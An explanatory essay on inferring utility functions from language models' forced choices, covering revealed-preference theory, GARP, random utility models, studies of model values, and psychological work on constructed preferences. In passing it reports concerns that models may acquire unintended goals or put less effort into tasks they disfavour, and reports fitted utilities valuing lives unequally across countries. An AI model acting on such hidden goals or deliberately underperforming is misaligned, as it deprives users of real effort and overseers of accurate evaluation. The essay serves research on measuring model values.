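# Recovering preferences from a language model whose choices come from reasoning

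## The question and the basic terms

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chooses, not from what the agent says it values. Economists developed the idea for human consumers in the 1930s, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher shows a model pairs of options, records which one it picks from each pair, and looks for a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, that would account for the picks. This works well for an agent with a settled ranking of the options. But many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and it is unclear whether they had any ranking before they started writing.

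In a simple choice between two options, option A gives 10 tokens for certain, and option B gives a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The tokens are prize counters, like casino chips, and more is better.

Suppose a researcher gives a model this choice and it answers only "A". The model may dislike risk, it may have no preference and tend to pick whichever option comes first, or it may be imitating training text in which sensible people take the sure thing.

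Now suppose the model writes a paragraph before choosing. It writes that half of 20 is 10, so both options are worth 10 tokens on average, and that the sure amount carries no risk, so the answer is A. The paragraph includes a reason, but most of it is arithmetic that ends in a tie. A rule of taking the higher expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability) can't decide between these options, so the choice depends on the remark about risk. That remark may express a dislike of risk that the model already had, or the dislike may have arisen only as the model wrote it. If the prize were 22 tokens, the gamble would be worth 11 on average, and a model that follows the arithmetic would pick B, possibly without mentioning risk.

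### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so calling the sure 10 tokens good does not state a preference. X ≻ Y usually means that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ∼ Y that the agent is indifferent between them. A preference relation is the whole pattern of such comparisons over a set of options.

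A preference relation is orderly if it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

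*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls preferences coherent if they meet both conditions. When preferences over a finite list of options are coherent, an observer can assign each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. This assignment is a utility function. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, in which case any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. In a cardinal function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

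The gamble shows why the gaps matter. The three functions below assign utility to x tokens. All of them rank 20 tokens above 10 and 10 above nothing, so they are the same as ordinal functions over sure amounts.

| Utility of x tokens | Utility of the sure 10 | Average utility of the gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √x | 3.16 | 2.24 | A, the sure amount |
| x | 10 | 10 | Either |
| x² | 100 | 200 | B, the gamble |

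If utility is the square root of the number of tokens, the step from 0 to 10 tokens adds more utility than the step from 10 to 20, so the agent is risk averse. If utility is the square, the second step adds more, so the agent seeks risk. The two agents make the same choices between sure amounts but can choose differently between gambles. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used choices between gambles to make cardinal utility measurable. Their approach assumes that the agent values a gamble at the average of the utilities of its outcomes (the expected utility property), but an agent can rank sure amounts consistently without valuing gambles this way.

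Recovering preferences from a model's choices does not require the model to feel anything. Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns in choices. Their opponents, called mentalists, hold that preferences are states of mind that lead to choices, and many of them doubt that machines have any. Even so, the encyclopedia entry allows that a machine's behaviour may fit a preference relation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also sets aside states of mind and studies only dispositions to choose one thing over another.

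One mentalist argument matters even to someone with no interest in machine minds. A choice between two sweets may come straight from a liking for one of them. In the terms used for language models, that liking is a raw preference, which exists before any reasoning about the case. To rank university courses, a person has to combine her beliefs about what each course will lead to with how she values those results. Her ranking is a constructed preference, which forms while the chooser is answering. A choice between gambles could involve either kind.

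### Forced choice, and what counts as revealing a preference

Most experiments on language models' preferences use forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of the options shown, usually by its letter. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and end the prompt with "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'." They ask each question with the options in both orders, so that a bias towards the first option cancels out, and record how often the model picks each option.

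The format doesn't let an agent answer that it is indifferent. An agent that cares only about the average number of tokens is indifferent between the sure 10 and the gamble, but must still choose a letter. Asking the question repeatedly helps somewhat, because an indifferent agent may split its answers. However, it may also break every tie the same way, in which case its answers look the same as those of an agent with a firm preference.

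Researchers usually contrast revealed preferences, which are inferred from an agent's choices, with stated preferences, which are what the agent says it wants. Asking a model whether it is risk averse gets a stated preference, while offering it a gamble and observing what it does gets a revealed one. But researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Mazeika and colleagues count their own A-or-B questions as stated preferences, since the model only says which description it prefers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats a one-letter pick between two investment portfolios as a revealed preference, though no real money is invested.

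Wang and colleagues are stricter than either. In their experiments, the model names the task it prefers and then has to do it. They compare this to the way experimental economists pay people according to their choices, which gives people a reason to choose what they really want. They also reject an earlier experiment in which Gu, Wang and Han told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and asked whether to divert it. Wang and colleagues consider this case hypothetical and find it implausible that the model believed it was facing a real choice.

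Their standard is hard to apply to the gamble, since it is unclear what it would mean to pay a language model in tokens, and it isn't the only defensible standard. Philosophers have long noted that an observer can treat someone's answer to "which do you prefer?" as an introspective report or as one more piece of behaviour. If we treat the letter A as behaviour, it is a choice, though one with nothing at stake, and a ranking inferred from many such letters is a revealed preference in a wide sense of the term. The wide sense is convenient because it covers nearly all the experiments, but anyone who adopts it has to record separately whether the choice had consequences.

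### How a language model produces its answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token in this sense, which has nothing to do with the prizes in the gamble, is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model processes all the text so far and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token score, or logit. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the next step begins. Buchanan and Foster write the formula as

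P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw.

Suppose the score for "A" is one point higher than the score for "B" and every other token has negligible probability. The model then answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers A every time, however small the gap between the scores. A hundred identical answers at temperature 0 therefore show which score is higher but not by how much. Wang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1.0, while Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used 0 in *Incoherent Values*.

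When the whole answer is one letter, a researcher with access to the model's internals can read the two scores directly instead of sampling. Buchanan and Foster do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They compare the one-letter answer to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast, associative human thinking, as opposed to slow deliberation.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It comes out of the same process, token by token, and every token of it becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next scores. By the time the model gets to the letter, the scores for "A" and "B" depend on everything in the trace as well as on the question. The overall probability of answering A is therefore an average over all the traces the model might have written:

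P(A | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(A | question, trace)

Suppose half of a model's traces on the gamble end with the thought that a sure thing is safer, and almost always lead to A, while the other half end with the thought that only the gamble can pay 20, and almost always lead to B. Over many runs, the model picks each option half the time. A model that answers without a trace and gives both letters equal scores produces the same counts, even though the first model puts nearly all its probability on one option by the end of each trace and the second splits it evenly on every run.

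Developers now train models to reason in a separate stretch of text before the visible answer, and on some models users can switch this thinking on or off. Comparing the same model's answers with thinking on and off is a natural experiment, since the question and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed. Ajayi and colleagues run their forced choices both ways, and when thinking is on, they prompt the model to reason carefully first.

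Users can no longer turn off reasoning on the strongest models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for Claude, thinking is always on for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, though users can turn it off on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort settings. The guide to reasoning models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a request for no reasoning, while the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still accept one. Prompting doesn't reliably prevent reasoning either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a prompt line asking for a direct answer did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. An instruction to reply with only "A" or "B" therefore restricts the visible answer, but the model may still reason at length before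 giving it.

Outsiders cannot read the full reasoning trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI's interface does not return the reasoning text. Token probabilities are also unavailable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature settings and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. A researcher studying such a model therefore has only the answer letter, from as many repeated trials as the budget allows, and sometimes a summary of the reasoning.

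### Why the problem matters

Recovering a utility function from a model's choices makes sense if the choices reflect a ranking that stays the same across questions. A model that reasons may form its ranking while it answers, apply a rule such as computing expected values, or reason differently each time. The final answer, such as "A", doesn't show which process produced it.

Mazeika and colleagues ask models to compare 500 short descriptions of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and treat their letter-only answers as evidence about the models' values. They worry that a model might acquire goals its developers never intended, and that checking its outputs one at a time would miss them. If the model constructs its ranking only when asked, results from letter-only answers, whether worrying or reassuring, may not hold when the same model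 reasons.

Wang and colleagues add more practical reasons. A model that prefers some tasks to others might steer a conversation towards them or put less effort into the rest. A model with cyclic preferences that acts on someone's behalf is vulnerable to the stamp dealer's trick. Some philosophers also think preferences could be a basis for claims about the welfare of AI systems. Anthropic already reports tests of revealed preference in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

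Risk attitudes matter because people have begun to let language models make decisions about money. Buchanan and Foster point to models that negotiate for a client, prepare the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. A client cannot specify in advance how much risk she wants in every case the model will meet, so the model sometimes relies on its own default. The reason behind a model's choice can therefore affect the client's money. A model that took the sure 10 tokens only to break a tie will switch to the gamble as soon as the prize rises from 20 to 21, whereas a model whose utility follows the square root will keep taking the 10 tokens until the prize passes 40.

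## How a utility function is recovered from choices

Economists and psychologists developed two main ways to recover a utility function from choices. In one, an agent repeatedly spends a budget at different prices, and the researcher checks whether its purchases contradict each other. In the other, the agent chooses between pairs of options many times, and the researcher estimates how far apart the options are in utility from how often the agent picks each one. Researchers have used both on language models.

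### Choices from budgets

Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on two goods. The first costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, so the prices are (1,2). The agent spends all 10 on 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, the bundle (2,4). It could have bought the bundle (4,2) for only 8, so its choice reveals that it prefers (2,4) to (4,2).

Paul Samuelson started this line of work in 1938 by proposing that a consumer who buys one bundle when she could afford another should never buy the second when she could afford the first. With three or more goods, a chain of choices can be contradictory, like the stamp collector's cycle, even when no two choices in it conflict. Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's condition to chains in 1950. Both men reasoned about a consumer's demand at every possible price. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what a researcher can conclude from a finite list of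 purchases, and in 1982 Hal Varian restated Afriat's condition in the form now used, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the exact statement. Here xₜ denotes the bundle an agent buys on occasion t, pₜ denotes the prices on that occasion, and pₜ · x is the cost of any bundle x at those prices.

- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ, meaning that xₛ cost no more than what the agent bought.
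- xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.
- GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ. When the agent bought xₛ, in other words, xₜ must not have been cheaper.

Now suppose the agent from the example later faces prices (2,1), again with 10 to spend, and buys (4,2).

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
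| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,2) | (2,4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2,1) | (4,2) | 10 | 8 |

The agent bought each bundle when the other was cheaper, so each is revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. Both times, the agent bought more of the more expensive good. If more of each good is better, no utility function can explain these purchases, because (2,4) would need both a higher and a lower utility than (4,2).

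By Afriat's theorem, the following three statements are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. There is a continuous, monotone and concave utility function U such that each xₜ has the highest U of all the bundles the agent could afford on occasion t.

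The second statement connects the other two. The number uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is roughly how much utility one more unit of money would have added. A computer can solve the inequalities, and the solution gives a utility function U(x) equal to the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ).

For instance, suppose the agent buys (4,3) at prices (1,2) and (3,4) at prices (2,1). It spends 10 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 11, so neither choice reveals a preference between the two bundles, and GARP holds. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the resulting utility is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, minus 10. A smooth function, −(x₁^−1.41 + x₂^−1.41), fits the two purchases equally well. With a budget of 10 at prices (1,4), the first function implies that the agent buys only the first good, while the second implies that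 it buys about 3.1 units of the first and 1.7 of the second. Passing GARP guarantees that some utility function fits, but usually many do, and they can imply different choices in situations the researcher hasn't observed.

A single inconsistent choice in a hundred purchases is enough to violate GARP. Afriat's efficiency index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how bad the violation is. The researcher picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ cost at most e times what the agent spent. Lowering e first removes the comparisons in which xₛ cost nearly as much as the agent spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example above, the agent spent 10 on both occasions and the other bundle cost 8, so the contradiction lasts until e falls to 0.8, and the index is 0.8. People often read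 this as the agent wasting up to a fifth of its money.

Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if some bundle cost exactly the agent's budget. He proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this, provided the agent always spends the whole budget. Another measure is the amount a trader could earn from the contradiction. The trader buys each of the two bundles where it costs 8 and sells it to the agent where the agent pays 10, earning 4 of the 20 the agent spends.

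### Budget tests on language models

Yiting Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023. They had it divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. The average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a richer test might find more violations.

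Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the method to moral questions, where there is nothing to buy. His survey has five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and a model rates its agreement with each from 0 to 5. In the first round it can give any answers it likes. In the other 160 rounds, the answers have to meet a constraint that works like a budget. One such constraint is

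2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

so one more point of agreement with the first statement costs two points elsewhere. Seror varied which statement was expensive and which end of each scale counted as zero. Because models often got the arithmetic wrong, he didn't ask them to work out valid answers. He showed them 100 randomly drawn sets of answers that met the constraint and asked for the number of one option.

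He ran this on 39 models in October 2024 and compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated agents that picked at random from the same options. Seven models scored higher than 95% of the random agents, and two of those scored higher than 99%. If all 39 had been picking at random, about two would have passed the 95% mark, so seven is too many to put down to chance, though one or two of them may have been lucky. Several other models picked "Option 1" in every round, and one added a note that its pick was random.

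The raw scores were low even for models that passed, with one as low as 0.33. Seror argues that the scores understate the models' consistency, since a model's preferred answers may not be among the 100 it is shown. He also fitted a utility function to each of the seven, with an ideal answer to each question. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, answered 0 to every question in the unconstrained round, but its fitted ideal answers lie between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that it may have been censoring itself at first. Its later picks may instead have been close to random, which would also put the fitted ideals near the middle of the scale. He treats these fits as secondary because none of the models satisfies GARP exactly.

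### Noisy choices between pairs

A language model asked the same question ten times at temperature 1 may answer A seven times and B three times. A ranking alone can't account for that. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to handle such inconsistent judgments, which became the first random utility model. Each time an agent considers an option, its utility is an average value plus random noise, and the agent picks the option with the higher utility. The noise often reverses the order of two options whose average utilities are close, but almost never does so when they are far apart.

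Thurstone's noise follows a bell curve. The utility of an option x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the chance of picking x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula follows from a fact about bell curves. If the two utilities vary independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with the means subtracted and the variances added.

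The softmax form is

P(x ≻ y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y)))

which is the formula that turns token scores into probabilities, with utilities in place of scores. It is a random utility model too. It results when the noise follows a double-exponential curve, one of the cases that *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) simulates. Its advantage is that a researcher can easily work backwards from a choice rate to a gap in utility:

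u(x) − u(y) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If an agent picks x 73% of the time, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27) = ln 2.70, or about 1.

| How often the agent picks x | Gap in the softmax form | Gap in the Thurstone form, σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |

These gaps are measured in units of the agent's noise. If an agent's average utilities stay the same while its noise doubles, every estimated gap halves. If an agent picks x every time, its choices don't give a finite estimate of the gap. After 20 picks out of 20, any softmax gap above about 1.8 is plausible. Researchers handle this by comparing both options with others whose utilities lie between theirs, then adding up the smaller gaps.

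The model is also testable because utility gaps add up. If an agent picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, each softmax gap is 1, so the gap between x and z should be 2 and the agent should pick x over z 88% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no assignment of utilities fits all three rates.

### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika and colleagues applied the Thurstone form to 500 outcomes, each a short description of the world. There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so they chose pairs in stages. They began by comparing each outcome with two others, chosen at random, and fitted a mean and a variance for every outcome. Then they asked about a batch of 500 pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons, and refitted. They repeated this until they had 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total.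 For each pair they collected 20 answers at temperature 1, ten with the options in each order.

To check the fit, the researchers asked the model about randomly chosen pairs they had held out, and counted how often the fitted utilities predicted which option it picked more often. The predictions were right for 92.0% of pairs with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and 50.3% with a simulated agent that answered by coin flip.

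Across 23 models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The numbers better support a weaker conclusion. Two outcomes drawn at random from the list are often very far apart, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth and receiving a kayak, and almost any sensible ranking gets such pairs right. A very small model may also fail because it doesn't follow the question, in which case part of the rise with scale comes from better reading rather than more coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues have since challenged the finding by varying the amounts in the options step by step.

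Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to gambles as well as sure outcomes, and found that in more capable models the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. They calculated exchange rates between lives by fitting a curve U = a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then finding the numbers at which two countries' curves gave the same utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The rate is very sensitive to gaps between the curves because they are logarithmic. If one country's curve is lower by the difference in utility between saving one person and saving ten, each life there is valued a tenth as much.

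The order of the options affected the answers. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled option A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out answers.

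That is good evidence that the averaging helps, but the split doesn't have to mean exact indifference, because a strong pull towards one letter can hide a moderate preference. Suppose a model prefers the car by a softmax gap of 1 and favours the letter A by a gap of 5. It picks the car 99.8% of the time when the car is A and 1.8% of the time when it is B. The average is 50.8%, which implies a gap of only 0.03.

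The fitted utilities for GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the option labels or put them after long software logs. Changing the temperature also barely changed the fitted means, with correlations above 0.99.

Later studies have adapted the procedure. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asks about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each, so it doesn't have to choose which pairs to ask about. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) collects 12,500 comparisons over 500 items, reads the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, and gives every item the same variance. This halves the number of parameters, but the fit can no longer show whether a model is more erratic about some items than others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) adds a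 useful check that saving more members of the same group gets a higher utility. It also counts each answer that isn't a clear choice as half a vote for each option, so a model that refuses to choose looks the same as one that is indifferent.

### What the methods assume

Both methods rely on five assumptions about the agent and its choices. A language model could break any of them.

1. The agent has one ordering across all the questions. The fit pools thousands of separate conversations as though one agent had answered them all. Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since there is no clear reason for its answers in different roles to agree. He cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which telling models to act as a particular kind of expert made them violate GARP considerably more.

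2. The agent sees the options as the researcher describes them. "You receive a kayak" may mean a boat to paddle, a boat to sell, or something that happens to the user and not to the model. If a model changes its answer when the researcher rewords an option, it may be inconsistent, or it may have understood the new wording differently.

3. The noise is unrelated to the content of the options. The Thurstone form draws the noise for each outcome separately. If a model writes a reasoning trace that happens to bring up the rights of AI systems, every outcome that involves AI may move up together. Noise of this kind comes from a consideration, and a different set of questions would bring up different ones.

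4. The researcher knows the agent's beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each model compares an outcome with its own picture of the present. A model that believes someone has already cured cancer may give a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured. In the same way, a model that doubts the stated 50% chance of winning 20 tokens may turn the gamble down without disliking risk.

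5. The agent's choices respond to the outcomes. A model may instead respond to the letter A, to the option that looks more like a safe answer, or to what it expects an examiner to approve of. These habits can be very consistent, so a good fit doesn't rule them out.

A researcher can relax some of these assumptions. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a counterpart of Afriat's theorem for agents whose beliefs are unknown. An agent's choices between portfolios satisfy their condition exactly when some set of beliefs and a concave utility function can together explain those choices. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that applied the condition to a language model.

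### What a representation theorem proves

Afriat's result is a representation theorem, meaning it proves that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, accounts for it. Researchers can therefore use the axioms as a test, since a violation rules out every such objective. The test is complete because some objective exists whenever the axioms hold. Andrews notes that once a list of purchases passes GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they don't fit a utility function. The fits to pairwise answers are weaker in this respect, since they only measure how well a set of numbers predicts the choices.

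The theorem shows that the agent chooses as if it were maximising a utility, not that a utility causes the choices. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods can be written in one line of code, with no step that compares one bundle with another. Yet its purchases satisfy GARP at any prices, because they are exactly the ones that maximise x₁ × x₂. The program's efficiency index is 1, so we can't tell from a score like GPT-3.5's 0.997 whether the model was weighing up the goods or following some simple rule for dividing money.

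Seror keeps to the as-if reading. He writes that a model's consistency may come from imitating the moral talk in its training data, and that his method is neutral about the source. Mazeika and colleagues go further, claiming that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization". Their main evidence for something inside the model comes from probes, simple statistical models trained to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the language model's internal activity as it processes the description. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model but came close to matching the utilities fitted from the choices on larger ones. This shows that the information is present in the larger models. To show that the choices depend on it, a researcher would have to change that activity and see whether the answers change.

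Andrews suggests that developers could also train models to be consistent by penalising them for an efficiency index below 1. He is clear that this wouldn't make them good, because a model may satisfy every axiom and still have beliefs and a utility function that "could be terrible". For example, an agent that always prefers the outcome in which more people die is as coherent as one that always prefers fewer deaths. Similarly, reversing all of GPT-4o's answers would reverse the ranking of outcomes in its fitted utilities but leave the accuracy at 92%.

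## Raw preferences and constructed preferences

A utility function can fit an agent's choices perfectly even if the agent had no ranking before anyone asked. Psychologists have studied this possibility in people since the late 1960s. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), introduces it with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people may have existing values, like body temperature, that they report with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, just as people may know their values directly, the way they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", just as people may form their values while answering.

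Slovic thinks the last umpire's view fits the evidence best, at least for important, complex or unfamiliar options such as gambles, jobs and surgical treatments.

A raw preference is a ranking that exists before the agent reasons about the case, while a constructed preference forms as the agent answers, from whatever considerations come up. The distinction has little to do with quality, since a raw preference can be a prejudice and a constructed one can come from careful thought. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent thinks. Someone may deliberate for a week and recognise what she wanted all along, or put a ranking together in a second from the first thing that catches her eye.

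Psychologists cannot directly observe people forming a ranking, so they test for it by varying the frame, which is any feature of the question or answering procedure that leaves the options unchanged. An agent that reports a ranking it already has should give the same ranking when the researcher describes the options in different words (description invariance) or asks for a price or a rating instead of a choice (procedure invariance).

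### Preference reversals

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested procedure invariance with pairs of bets like this one.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. That price should be the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the student finds as good as the bet. A student who prefers the safer bet should therefore ask more for it than for the other.

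The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. They rarely made the reverse mistake of choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% (a) | 42.5% (b) |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% (c) | 45.9% (d) |

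Random slips can't produce this table. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and misreports the true order at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Both error rates cancel out of the algebra, which leaves

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. Since sampling error might account for a small excess, Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the nearest possible case, p = 0.5. If p were 0.5, b and c should be equal, but they are 42.5% and 3.1%.

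Their explanation is that people do different things in the two tasks. To set a price, a person starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually too little. The selling prices of the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while those of the safer bets averaged 7 cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the odds matter more. In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money after making every decision three times, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers. Six agreed quickly, three agreed only after he showed them how he could use their answers as a money pump, and two refused. One man who defended his answers said his choices and prices were just "two different models."

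Economists did not like this result. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, listed thirteen objections and possible flaws that would make it irrelevant to economics, and designed experiments to address them. According to Slovic, they added special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, controlled for income and task order, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved oddly around psychologists. The reversals still occurred. Other economists raised the stakes or laid the money on the desk in front of participants, and still found many reversals.

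A reversal could mean that a person's choices are cyclic, or that choosing and pricing rank the bets differently. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished these explanations in 1990 by also offering an amount of cash between the two prices a person had named. Suppose a woman chose the safer bet but priced it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. The experimenter offers her $5 against each bet. If she takes the riskier bet over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she takes the $5 both times, her choices are consistent and she overpriced the riskier bet. Only 10% of the reversals were cycles. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, mostly from overpricing the riskier bet.

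So a researcher who had asked these people only for choices would have found orderly preferences in most cases, and no sign that prices would rank the same bets differently. The same could happen with the A-or-B questions that researchers put to language models, where some have since looked for reversals. A person may still have a raw ranking that her prices distort, but the experiments don't show that her choices measure it without distortion.

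### Choosing by reasons

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people facing a hard choice construct their preferences by looking for reasons that would settle it and that they could defend to themselves and others. They count anything that affects the decision as a reason, whether or not the chooser can put it into words, because people often don't know what moved them and give a false explanation when asked.

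One experiment they describe is relevant to ties like the one between 10 sure tokens and a 50% chance of 20. People saw two gift packages of cash and coupons with one amount missing, and filled in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive. When they chose between the packages a week later, 88% took the one that was better on whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. A softmax fit to those choices would give a utility gap of about 2 between packages that the same people had set equal, whereas an even split would give a gap of 0.

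Reasons can also conflict, and then people tend to put the decision off. In another experiment, 66% of students said they would buy a Sony CD player on sale for $99, and the rest would wait. When the shop also had a better Aiwa player on sale for $169, only 27% chose the Sony, 27% chose the Aiwa, and 46% chose to wait. When an inferior Aiwa at $105 replaced the better one, 73% chose the Sony. If each option has a fixed utility, adding an option can't make waiting more popular, with or without random noise. The students might have learned something about the market from the second bargain, so the experimenters also ran a version with real prizes and no option to wait. When students could swap $1.50 for a metal pen, 75% swapped, but only 47% did when they could have either the metal pen or a pair of plastic ones.

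In another example, students imagined having just taken a hard exam. Of those told they had passed, 54% would buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, as would 57% of those told they had failed. Among those who did not yet know, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to postpone the decision until the result came out. Shafir and colleagues suggest that the holiday is a reward after a pass and a consolation after a failure, and that a student who doesn't yet know the result has no definite reason to go.

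Many Labs 2, a large replication project, failed in 2018 to reproduce one of their best-known results, which involved a custody dispute. In the original study, 64% of people chose a parent with striking strengths and weaknesses when asked who should be awarded the child, and 55% chose that same parent when asked who should be denied. The general proposal doesn't depend on this result, but some of these effects are fragile.

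In all these studies the experimenter influences the reasons through the options or the question. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked people to produce the reasons themselves. Forty-nine students rated brands of strawberry jam, and those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated them. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and those who analysed their reasons or rated every feature of every course made choices further from expert opinion.

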